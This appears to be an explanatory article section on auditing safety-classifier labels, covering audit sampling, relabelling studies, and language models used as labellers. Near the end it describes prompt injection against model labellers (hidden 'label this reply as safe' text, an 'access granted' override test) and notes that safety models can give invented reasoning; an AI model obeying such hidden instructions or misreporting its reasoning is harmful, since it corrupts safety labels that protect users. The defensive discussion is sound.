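If the classifier detected these injuries as well as it detected the labelled ones, it would pass almost none of them. If it couldn't distinguish them from harmless snippets, it would still flag about a quarter and pass 14. The actual number is probably in between, because the people who labelled the training data may have overlooked the same kinds of injury. Most training snippets had only one labeller, so if those labellers also missed 9% of injuries, the classifier was trained to treat the missed ones as harmless.

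The figure of 19 depends on several assumptions, which push it in different directions.

| Assumption | How it could be wrong | Effect on the estimate of 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Every disagreement was over a real injury | One labeller sometimes raised a false alarm | Lower: about 4 if only half were injuries |
| The labellers were equally careful | One missed 300 injuries and the other 91 | Lower: about 13 |
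| The labellers' misses were independent | Both overlooked the same subtle injuries | Higher |
| The auditor settled every disagreement correctly | The auditor called some injuries harmless | Higher |
| Both labellers were right whenever they both said "Yes" | They sometimes misread a harmless snippet in the same way | Slightly higher |

The assumption that the two labellers miss injuries independently is the hardest to defend. If the test set contained another 50 injuries too subtle for either labeller to notice, the total would be about 69, but the number of disagreements would be the same. We therefore can't tell from the counts whether the labellers overlooked a handful of injuries or dozens.

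The researchers reread the four snippets that at least one classifier had missed. Rereading recorded misses can show that some weren't really misses, but finding unrecorded misses requires rereading snippets that the labellers called harmless and the classifier passed.

### What each check catches

Developers can look for errors before, during and after labelling.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
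|---|---|---|
| Entry test with gold items | People who haven't understood the rule | Occasional mistakes, and problems that begin later |
| Hidden gold items | Tiredness, carelessness and changing thresholds | Mistakes in the staff's own answers |
| Double labelling | One person's slips | Mistakes that both people make |
| Staff audit of a sample | Mistakes that labellers share | Very rare errors, and mistakes that staff share |
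| Tracking each labeller over time | Sudden changes and unusual rates of "Yes" | A habit that everyone has from the start |
| Comparing the vendor's form with the instructions | Missing answers and altered questions | Mistakes that people make on a correct form |

Someone who misses 9% of injuries would get all ten gold snippets in the injury project's entry test right, and so pass, 39% of the time if every snippet contained an injury, and more often if some were harmless. Gold items are also easier than much of the real work, because staff have to avoid debatable ones.

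Hidden gold items test labellers without their knowing. Measuring misses requires a higher proportion of harmful items than labellers see in ordinary work, because 200 gold items chosen at random would include only about five injuries at the injury test set's prevalence. But Levari's experiments on changing prevalence suggest that adding too many harmful items could change what labellers count as harmful.

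Even 50 gold items give only a rough measure of one person's error rate. If all 50 contain an injury and a labeller misses four, their true miss rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. Hidden gold items are therefore better for spotting a very careless labeller than for ranking careful ones. When several good labellers give the same answer and it differs from the gold answer, staff should check the gold answer too.

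Tracking has the same limitation. Redwood's labelling page displayed each person's running total, which was 7,193 in the screenshot that Ziegler and colleagues published. If someone labels 7,000 random snippets, about 171 would be injurious, and chance would typically move that count up or down by about 13. A labeller who misses 30% of the injuries would report about 120, which stands out clearly, but one who misses 9% would report about 156, which could easily be chance.

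These comparisons work only if developers assign items at random. A labeller who gets all the war stories will say "Yes" more often than one who gets the school romances. Comparing labellers also can't reveal a misunderstanding they have all shared from the start, so tracking doesn't replace an audit.

Checking the form takes little time. Any member of staff who labelled ten snippets in the vendor's interface would probably have noticed the missing "Unsure" option. Similar checks are useful after labelling. A bug in Redwood's rewriting tool put 15 snippets based on the validation set (data kept aside for choosing between versions of a classifier) into the training set. The researchers found the bug after training the final classifiers and concluded that it hadn't affected their results. A search for near-duplicates across the datasets might have caught it, though no test of labellers could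 have.

Ziegler and colleagues don't report how many items staff reread in their audit or how many mistakes they found, so readers can't use it to estimate how many errors remain. An audit report should include at least how many items staff reread, how they chose them, and how many labels they changed.

### Which items should auditors reread?

An audit can estimate how many labels are wrong, or it can find as many wrong labels as possible. To estimate an error rate, auditors should reread items chosen at random, because a random sample resembles the whole dataset. To find errors, they should reread items whose labels look suspicious, such as those on which a labeller and a model disagree.

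Ziegler, commenting online as dmz, described a check of another part of the injury project, in which contractors compared pairs of story completions for quality. Staff reread 100 random comparisons from an early round and disagreed with five. Four of those disagreements were over whether one completion was better or the two were tied. Another ten comparisons seemed borderline. Because the sample was random, 5% is a fair estimate for that round, although the true rate could be from about 2% to 11%. The estimate doesn't apply to the injury labels, because labellers were answering a different question.

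For *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study of attacks on language models, two of the researchers labelled 240 replies, deliberately including many on which automatic judges disagreed. Of the 240, 108 (45%) were neither clearly safe nor clearly harmful. Ordinary replies would probably include far fewer doubtful cases, and the researchers warn that the proportions in this sample don't estimate how often the attacks succeed.

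A set of labels can contain errors even if a random audit finds none. If a share p of the labels is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in n random items is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p is about 3/n. Auditors who check n items and find no errors can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. For 300 items, this limit is about 1%.

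Rare harms need much larger samples. The 19 overlooked injuries in the illustration would be about 0.02% of the snippets labelled harmless. To rule out a rate that high, auditors would need:

n = 3 / 0.0002 = 15,000 clean items

Labellers for *Paved with True Intents* took a median of 57 seconds per prompt, which included writing down what the user wanted. At that speed, rereading 15,000 items would take about 240 hours. Finding one error would raise the upper limit on the error rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and finding two would raise it to about 6.3/n. The 3/n rule also assumes that auditors never miss an injury. If they miss 9%, they would need to reread about 16,500 items.

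Even this wouldn't be enough to confirm the final injury classifier's record. Hidden misses can only be among the roughly 73,700 snippets that labellers called harmless and the classifier passed. If auditors reread 15,000 of these and found no misses, there could still be up to about 15 hidden misses, seven times the number recorded. If there were only two, auditors would have to reread 78% of the snippets, or about 57,000, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

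Combining the two kinds of sample makes more sense. Suppose the household chatbot's company has 10,000 replies labelled safe. It rereads 500 suspicious ones, including every reply that mentions a chemical. It also rereads a random 950 of the other 9,500.

| Group | Replies | Reread | Errors found | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 500 | 500 | 40 | 40 |
| The rest | 9,500 | 950 | 2 | 20 |
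| Total | 10,000 | 1,450 | 42 | 60 |

Each error in the random sample stands for ten, because the company reread one in ten of those replies. So the estimated error rate is 60 in 10,000, or 0.6%. If the company had reread only the suspicious replies, it would have found an error rate of 8%, which is correct for that group but far too high for the whole dataset. If it had reread 1,450 replies chosen at random, it would have found about nine errors instead of 42.

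The estimate for the rest is still rough, because two errors in 950 are consistent with anywhere from about two to 72 errors in the whole group. The company should report this range and, if it needs a more precise error rate, spend any further rereading time on this group.

For the injury test set, the suspicious snippets could include those that the final classifier scored just below its threshold and those that another of the four classifiers flagged. Auditors would still need a random sample to look for injuries that all four classifiers scored as clearly harmless, because neither method would find them.

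### What researchers found when they relabelled data

Targeted checks have found many label errors in well-known test sets. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten datasets of images, text and audio. They flagged the items where a model's probability for the recorded label fell furthest below its probability for the most likely alternative. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged item, except in the two largest datasets, where workers reviewed only a random sample of the flagged items.

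On average, 51% of the flagged items had label errors. So even a good method of choosing suspicious items produces many false alarms, and developers shouldn't automatically replace a label because a model predicts a different one. The estimated error rate averaged at least 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10.12% for a collection of quick drawings. These are minimum estimates because the workers did not review unflagged items.

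Northcutt and colleagues counted an item as an error if fewer than three workers supported the recorded label, so their count includes some items that were merely ambiguous. In a set of 25,000 film reviews labelled positive or negative, they counted 725 errors (2.9%). A majority supported the opposite label in 173 of these (0.7% of all the reviews), and no answer had a majority in the other 552. A safety audit should report clear errors separately from items on which the auditors couldn't agree.

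The researchers then tested whether the errors changed how models compared on two image datasets. Correcting the labels did not change the models' overall ranking. On the mislabelled items, however, larger models did better than smaller ones against the original labels but worse against the corrected ones. The larger models had apparently learned some of the labellers' systematic mistakes, which the original labels counted as correct answers. On one of the datasets, a small model would have overtaken a larger one if the share of mislabelled items had risen by 6%. A safety classifier could also score higher by repeating its labellers' systematic mistakes.

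For *Paved with True Intents* (June 2026), six students relabelled difficult prompts from WildGuardMix without seeing the original labels. The binary label changed for 27.5% of the prompts: 15.2% went from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. Changes from safe to harmful were more common among adversarial prompts, which disguise what the user wants, than among the others (18.7% compared with 7.0%).

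The researchers had left out nearly all the easy prompts, so the 27.5% can't be taken as the error rate for all of WildGuardMix. The students also disagreed with each other. If roughly half their answers were "harmful", their kappa of 0.55 implies that two students gave different binary answers about 22% of the time. They disagreed with the original labels only slightly more often than they disagreed with each other, so many of the changes may reflect ordinary disagreement over hard prompts.

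Training on the new labels, which replaced more than a quarter of the originals, raised the classifier's average F1 only slightly, from 0.800 to 0.811. A classifier can average out many scattered errors during training, but not errors in the test set. Errors that follow a pattern, such as always overlooking one kind of poisoning, would probably harm training more.

After clinicians had labelled the 600 test posts in CRADLE BENCH, Byun and colleagues flagged 131 for rechecking because the labels differed from the answers given by GPT and Claude models. A board-certified psychologist then decided whether to keep or revise each flagged label. The flagged share, 22%, measures disagreement rather than label error, and Byun and colleagues acknowledge that both models were plausibly wrong in many of these cases.

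Choosing items this way can favour the models used to choose them, here GPT-5 and Claude, which the researchers later tested on the same benchmark. If a clinician had made a mistake that these models didn't make, the models' disagreement with the label could trigger a correction and improve their scores. If the models had made the same mistake, the label would stay wrong and their answer would still be marked correct. A mistake that only a different model avoided wouldn't trigger a review. It would be fairer to add a random sample of the unflagged posts to the review, and to have the psychologist judge every post without knowing why it was chosen.

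Another way to find label errors is to reread every item. *ATBench* (2026) did this before releasing its dataset of trajectories, which are records of the steps an AI agent takes during a task. Graduate students with experience in agent safety reviewed labels that an automatic process had produced and filtered. They changed few of the safe or unsafe labels. But in 129 of the trajectories that stayed unsafe, they made 165 corrections to the more detailed labels: 64 to the source of the risk, 67 to how the agent failed, and 34 to the real-world harm it caused.

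An audit that checked only the yes-or-no answer would have missed all 165 of these errors. They wouldn't affect a simple filter's error rates, but they would mislead a developer who used the dataset to find out why agents fail. The true number may be higher, because the students were checking existing labels, and people may accept a plausible label that they wouldn't have chosen themselves. The relabelling for *Paved with True Intents* avoided this problem by hiding the original labels.

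Some audits start with a classifier's apparent failures. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reviewed 1,420 cases in which its safety filter and an English-language benchmark disagreed. It concluded that 77% of the apparent false negatives were label errors, in which the benchmark had labelled harmless content as harmful. Examples included obvious exaggeration, paraphrasing exercises and requests to view public information. Only 3% of the apparent false positives were label errors.

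If those judgements are right, the filter missed harm far less often than the benchmark indicated. Suppose a filter passes 100 of 1,000 items that a benchmark labels harmful, and 77 of the 100 are really harmless. The filter has missed 23 of 923 harmful items, so its false negative rate is 2.5%, not 10%. Here the label errors count correct decisions as misses, whereas in the injury illustration they hide real misses, so developers can't assume that label errors always skew a classifier's results in the same direction.

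But rereading only a filter's failures can make the filter look better than it is, because correcting the benchmark's labels on those items can only raise its score. Harmful items that both the benchmark and the filter treated as safe are never rechecked. In this audit, the people who reread the failures had also built the filter, and they judged the items by the filter's written rules. Developers could make such an audit more balanced by giving independent judges a mixture of apparent failures and successes, without revealing which are which.

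Auditors can also mistake a difference between two policies for a label error. In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) describe their system for judging replies against written safety policies and list cases where they think it corrected a dataset's label. In one case, a chatbot gives instructions for treating diabetes with cinnamon and raw eggs. The reply was labelled safe in the JailJudge dataset, but Suleymanov and colleagues called it unsafe because a policy from MLCommons, an industry group, forbids presenting false information as fact.

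Someone who followed the advice instead of taking insulin could die, but whether the original label was an error depends on the rule that JailJudge's labellers had to apply. If their definition covered only deliberate misuse, they may have applied it correctly, and the definition needs fixing. Correcting only this label would leave every similar reply in the dataset marked safe. Auditors should record which line of the original definition a label breaks. If they can't find one, they should send the item to the people who write the definition.

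## What changes when a language model does the labelling?

Instead of using human labellers, developers can give a language model their labelling definition and each item, and the model returns a label, sometimes with reasons. If they change the definition, they only need to give the model the new text. The injury classifier was never given Redwood's definition and learned only from labelled snippets, so changing the definition would have meant relabelling the snippets and retraining the classifier.

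OpenAI released a model for this purpose, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025. Anyone can download it in a larger (120b) or smaller (20b) version. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), it takes a policy and a piece of content and returns a decision with its reasoning. The approach still depends on human labels, because OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner, the internal tool on which gpt-oss-safeguard is based, by rewarding it for matching the correct judgements of human experts.

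OpenAI's labelling model also still needs someone to write the policy. In March 2026 OpenAI published ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, written as prompts for that model. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) says that even experienced teams often struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules, which can lead to inconsistent enforcement.

### Turning a definition into a prompt

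The developer puts the policy in the system message, which holds the model's standing instructions, and the content to be labelled in the user message. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends dividing the policy into four parts. The last column of this table applies the guide's advice to the household chatbot.

| Part | What it contains | Household chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The task and the exact form of the answer | Judge only the reply, and return 1 for yes or 0 for no |
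| Definitions | Short explanations of key terms | An injury counts if a sensible adult would see a doctor about it |
| Criteria | What breaks the policy and what doesn't | Recommending anything on the hazard list is a 1, and warning against it is a 0 |
| Examples | Four to six short cases near the boundary, of both kinds | The ceiling light (1) and the warning about lung damage (0) |

Most of the guide's advice would also improve instructions for people. It tells developers to avoid words like "generally" and "usually", to state which rule takes precedence when two conflict, and to send ambiguous cases to a person. One of the teen policies uses near misses the way the household definition does. It allows a message explaining the dangers of the "Benadryl challenge", which involves taking too much of a medicine, but not one urging someone to try it.

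The guide suggests a policy of 400 to 600 tokens (roughly 300 to 450 English words), although the model can handle about 10,000 tokens. OpenAI bases this range on early testing but gives no results for it, and its own teen policy on dangerous activities is longer than that. The household definition would barely fit within the range. A company with many kinds of harm would have to shorten each policy or run them separately, because OpenAI found that adding policies to one prompt slightly reduced accuracy.

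The developer also chooses whether the model returns only a label, a label with the number of the rule that applies, or a label and rule number with a short explanation and a stated level of confidence. Asking for the rule number takes little extra work and makes disagreements easier to diagnose, as it does with human labellers. OpenAI claims that asking for an explanation also makes the model reason more carefully.

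A model can give a convincing explanation for a label without having followed the policy. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the models' reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy they were given. Developers should test whether the labels are correct and use the explanations mainly as clues to why a label is wrong.

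### How accurate is it?

In OpenAI's internal test, a model judges each item under several policies at once and scores only if every answer is right. The larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%. The general-purpose model from which OpenAI made the larger version scored 32.5%, and Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%. Accuracy on each policy is higher than these scores. If mistakes were independent, 46.3% would mean about 93% accuracy on each policy with ten policies, or about 86% with five. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so the scores are useful only for comparing models.

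*Paved with True Intents* provides an outside check by reporting results for the larger version on two public datasets that OpenAI had also used. The table gives F1 scores for that version and for the general-purpose model it is based on.

| Dataset | Model | OpenAI's result | *Paved with True Intents* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 0.793 | 0.643 |
| ToxicChat | gpt-oss-120b | 0.767 | 0.641 |
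| OpenAI's moderation data | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 0.829 | 0.780 |
| OpenAI's moderation data | gpt-oss-120b | 0.804 | 0.775 |

On ToxicChat, the special training raised the score by 0.026 in OpenAI's test and by 0.002 in the other. The same model's scores differed by 0.15 between the two tests. The wording of the policy probably explains much of this gap. OpenAI wrote a short prompt for ToxicChat based on its internal policies, and used the policies themselves for the moderation data. Differences in model settings or dataset version could also have contributed.

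Some of the apparent errors may also be differences between policies, since ToxicChat's labellers had their own idea of what was toxic. A company that wants to know whether a model can apply its policy needs to test the model on items that trusted people have labelled under that policy.

### Do models agree with each other?

Oesterling and colleagues had five language models label BeaverTails. Any two of the models, even two from the same family, disagreed on 10% to 20% of the texts. The researchers also list requests and replies from BeaverTails and WildGuardMix on which the models disagreed.

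| Request | Reply | Dataset's label | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to give someone Covid | Explains how to avoid infection | Safe | The request is harmful but the reply isn't |
| What a drug mule earns | Gives a range of payments per trip | Unsafe | The reply gives facts about a crime, but no instructions |
| Where to buy a term paper | Suggests looking for a reputable company | Safe | The reply helps with cheating, which may not count as a safety problem |
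| How to make a floor slippery | Suggests water, wax or butter | Safe | The danger depends on why the user wants to know |
| A story about the private life of a celebrity's trainer | Refuses | Unsafe | The reply is a refusal, but the dataset calls it unsafe |

The first four come from BeaverTails and the last from WildGuardMix. The last label looks like an error if it was meant for the reply, though it would make sense for the request.

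Oesterling and colleagues attribute the splits to the same three causes as for people. They class disagreement over a harmful request paired with a safe reply as a failure to carry out the task. But in the instruction they published, they asked the models only whether a text was "safe" or "unsafe". They included no policy and didn't tell the models to judge only the reply. A model that chose "unsafe" because of the Covid question may therefore have followed the instruction correctly.

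The 10% to 20% therefore measures how much models differ when they must supply their own definition of safety. Röttger and colleagues showed that detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement between people, and the same may be true of models. Developers could test this cheaply by giving the same models the same items with no definition, a short one and a detailed one, and comparing how often the models disagree.

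Oesterling and colleagues cite earlier work in which models disagreed less than people did on safety tasks, and infer that relabelling BeaverTails with different people could change 3,000 to 6,000 labels. The estimate is an extrapolation, since nobody relabelled the data. Models trained on similar text may agree because they make the same mistakes.

### Do models agree with people?

Lin and colleagues compared several automatic judges with their 11,100 human labels of chatbot replies. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, used a written rubric. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma are safety filters trained on built-in definitions of harm. In the researchers' own method, one copy of a small model, Qwen3-14B, argued against the reply, another defended it, and a third decided. The total costs are calculated from the researchers' cost per reply, at July and August 2025 prices.

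| Judge | Kappa with human labels | Cost of labelling all 11,100 replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | $10.02 |
| Qwen3-14B with debate | 0.73 | $4.58 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 0.35 | Not given |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | −0.01 | $0.13 |

Llama Guard's labels matched the human labels no better than chance, which is surprisingly bad for a dedicated safety filter. This may be partly because its definition of harm differed from the human labellers'.

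GPT-4o's score is probably too high, because it was one of the two models whose scores determined which human labels were rechecked. The same bias favours GPT-5 and Claude on CRADLE BENCH, and it could easily explain GPT-4o's small lead over Qwen3-14B.

A kappa of 0.76 is also hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree with each other on the same items. *Paved with True Intents* reports such a comparison for checks of machine-written descriptions of users' intent. The two human checkers agreed 80% of the time. A language model with the same rubric agreed with one of them, an expert, nearly as often, 74% of the time (kappa 0.48). With only 100 items, the difference could be chance, and judging a description of intent isn't the same as judging harm.

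In the study of long constitutional definitions, the researchers attributed some of the disagreements between people and models to systematic human errors. So human labels aren't always the better standard, and developers need a blind audit to find out which labels are right.

### What stays the same and what changes

A model can't fix a vague definition. If the household chatbot's policy doesn't mention asthma, the model still has to label advice that is dangerous for people with asthma as either harmful or harmless. People would probably disagree about such replies, which would alert the company to the gap. A single model labelling the whole dataset might give them all the same label, and the company wouldn't notice the gap. OpenAI suggests running a new policy through the model before release to find definitions that are too broad and examples that are unclear. Running it through several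 models would expose more gaps.

A language model costs much less than a human labeller. At GPT-4o's price in Lin and colleagues' study, labelling each of the 100,033 snippets in the injury test set once would cost about $90, possibly less because the snippets are short. A person would need about 1,600 hours at the 57 seconds per prompt that labellers took for *Paved with True Intents*, though that task included some writing.

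Labelling everything on a large platform still takes a lot of computation. OpenAI says safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power in some recent launches. For some subjects, such as biology and self-harm, it therefore uses small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant content and sends only that to Safety Reasoner. Anything the small classifiers overlook never reaches the better model, so they have to miss very little.

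Low cost makes it much easier to change the rules. When the household company adopted its rule about ladders, it had to find and relabel every affected reply. With a model, it can edit the policy and relabel all 10,000 replies the same day. It can also keep a downloaded model unchanged for years, whereas a model reached through another company's service may change or disappear. Unlike people, a model doesn't get tired or shift its threshold because injuries have become rare, if it's given each item separately.

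Having a model label an item again is less useful than having a second person label it. Taking the majority of three labels from the same model can remove random variation, but not a mistake that the model makes every time.

Shared mistakes are the most serious problem when the same model labels both the training data and the test set. Suppose the test set contains 1,000 dangerous replies and the model labels 100 of them safe. A classifier trained on that model's labels learns the same mistakes and passes those 100 replies, plus nine of the other 900. The measured false negative rate is 1%, but the true rate is 10.9%. The same can happen with human labels, but a group of people with different backgrounds is more likely to catch some of the 100.

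The risk is greater still when the labelling model also wrote the replies. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous mixture because it has the chemistry wrong, a second copy judging the reply may well repeat the mistake. But a good model may know far more chemistry than a crowd worker, and could catch the mix of bleach and vinegar that the household company's labellers missed.

A model can also follow instructions hidden in the text it is judging. A person who reads "label this reply as safe" in the middle of a reply will probably become suspicious. In one of OpenAI's tests, a user's message tried to make the model say "access granted" against the instructions in its system message. According to OpenAI, the larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard scored 0.728 on resisting this and the smaller one 0.512, where 1 is perfect. The test used them as chatbots, not labellers, so the rates may differ in labelling.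 Developers who use a model to label adversarial text should still include items with hidden instructions in their gold set.

### Dividing the work between people and models

A developer can have models label everything, then send the doubtful items to people. An item can be treated as doubtful if the model chooses "review" or if two models disagree. A model's stated confidence is a weaker signal until somebody has checked that its confident answers are usually right.

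Suppose two models label 10,000 of the household chatbot's replies, 200 of which are dangerous. The models disagree on 1,500, and people read those. Each model misses 20 dangerous replies, including ten that both miss. People who read only the disagreements won't see those ten, because both models labelled them safe. The company also needs people to read a random sample of the other 8,500, though a sample of 500 would probably contain at most one of the ten.

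*Paved with True Intents* provides the best support for spending human effort on doubtful items. The researchers used models to find 1,275 difficult prompts and had people label them and describe what each user wanted. They trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on these labels and descriptions. The paper reports that the model's average F1 on five outside tests rose from 0.749 to 0.836, compared with 0.807 for the larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard and 0.815 for GPT-5.4, a much newer general model from OpenAI. The experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing difficult prompts, because the researchers didn't train a model on the same number of ordinary ones. The descriptions of intent and the training method also contributed.

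This result fits OpenAI's advice that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that developers may prefer one for more complex risks. A model that reads a policy is therefore most useful when a harm is new, the rules are changing or there are few labelled examples. Once the definition is settled, it can be worth paying for human labels and training a dedicated classifier.

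The other arrangement is to have people label first and use a model to flag likely errors. Lin and colleagues did this, as did Byun and colleagues for their expert review. Northcutt and colleagues' results support it fairly strongly, since about half the labels their models flagged were wrong. But they studied ordinary images, text and audio, so the proportion may differ for safety labels.

In both arrangements, people should give their own answer before they see the model's, so that they don't simply approve a plausible label.

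### When a "human" label comes from a model

Crowd workers can use language models without telling anyone. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model, based on the workers' keystrokes and a classifier that detects machine-written text.

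In a follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2023), Veselovsky and colleagues estimated the rate of model use at about 30% when workers had no instructions about it. Asking workers not to use models and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the rate by about half.

These figures are a poor guide to safety labelling today. Models are now much better and easier to use, so more people may use them. But both studies asked people to write, and a model saves more time on a summary than on a yes-or-no label. Few people would paste a four-sentence story into a chatbot instead of reading it, though they might paste a 600-word reply. Redwood's labellers worked before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the injury labels are very probably human.

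A labeller's secret use of a language model is hard to detect when the answer is a single click, because there is no writing to examine. Ordinary gold items don't help much, since a good model will usually get them right. Developers could run several popular models on possible gold items and keep some that people find easy but the models get wrong. A labeller who repeatedly makes the same unusual mistakes as one model is worth questioning, although a few matches could be coincidence. Developers can also reduce the temptation by paying labellers enough to read long items properly.

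Undisclosed use also distorts comparisons between models and people, because a model may be compared partly with its own labels. Suppose a model and real human labellers agree on 80% of items. If 30% of the "human" labels actually come from that model, measured agreement rises to 86% (0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 100%). With equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, kappa rises from 0.6 to 0.72.

How much this matters depends on what the labels are for. Under a prescriptive definition, a model's label can be correct, but the developers lose an independent check. In a survey of people's own views, such as DICES, a model's label is worthless even if most people would have given the same answer, because it is not anyone's opinion. A dataset's documentation should therefore state whether labellers were allowed to use models, what the developers did to prevent or detect such use, and which labels a model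 proposed or changed.
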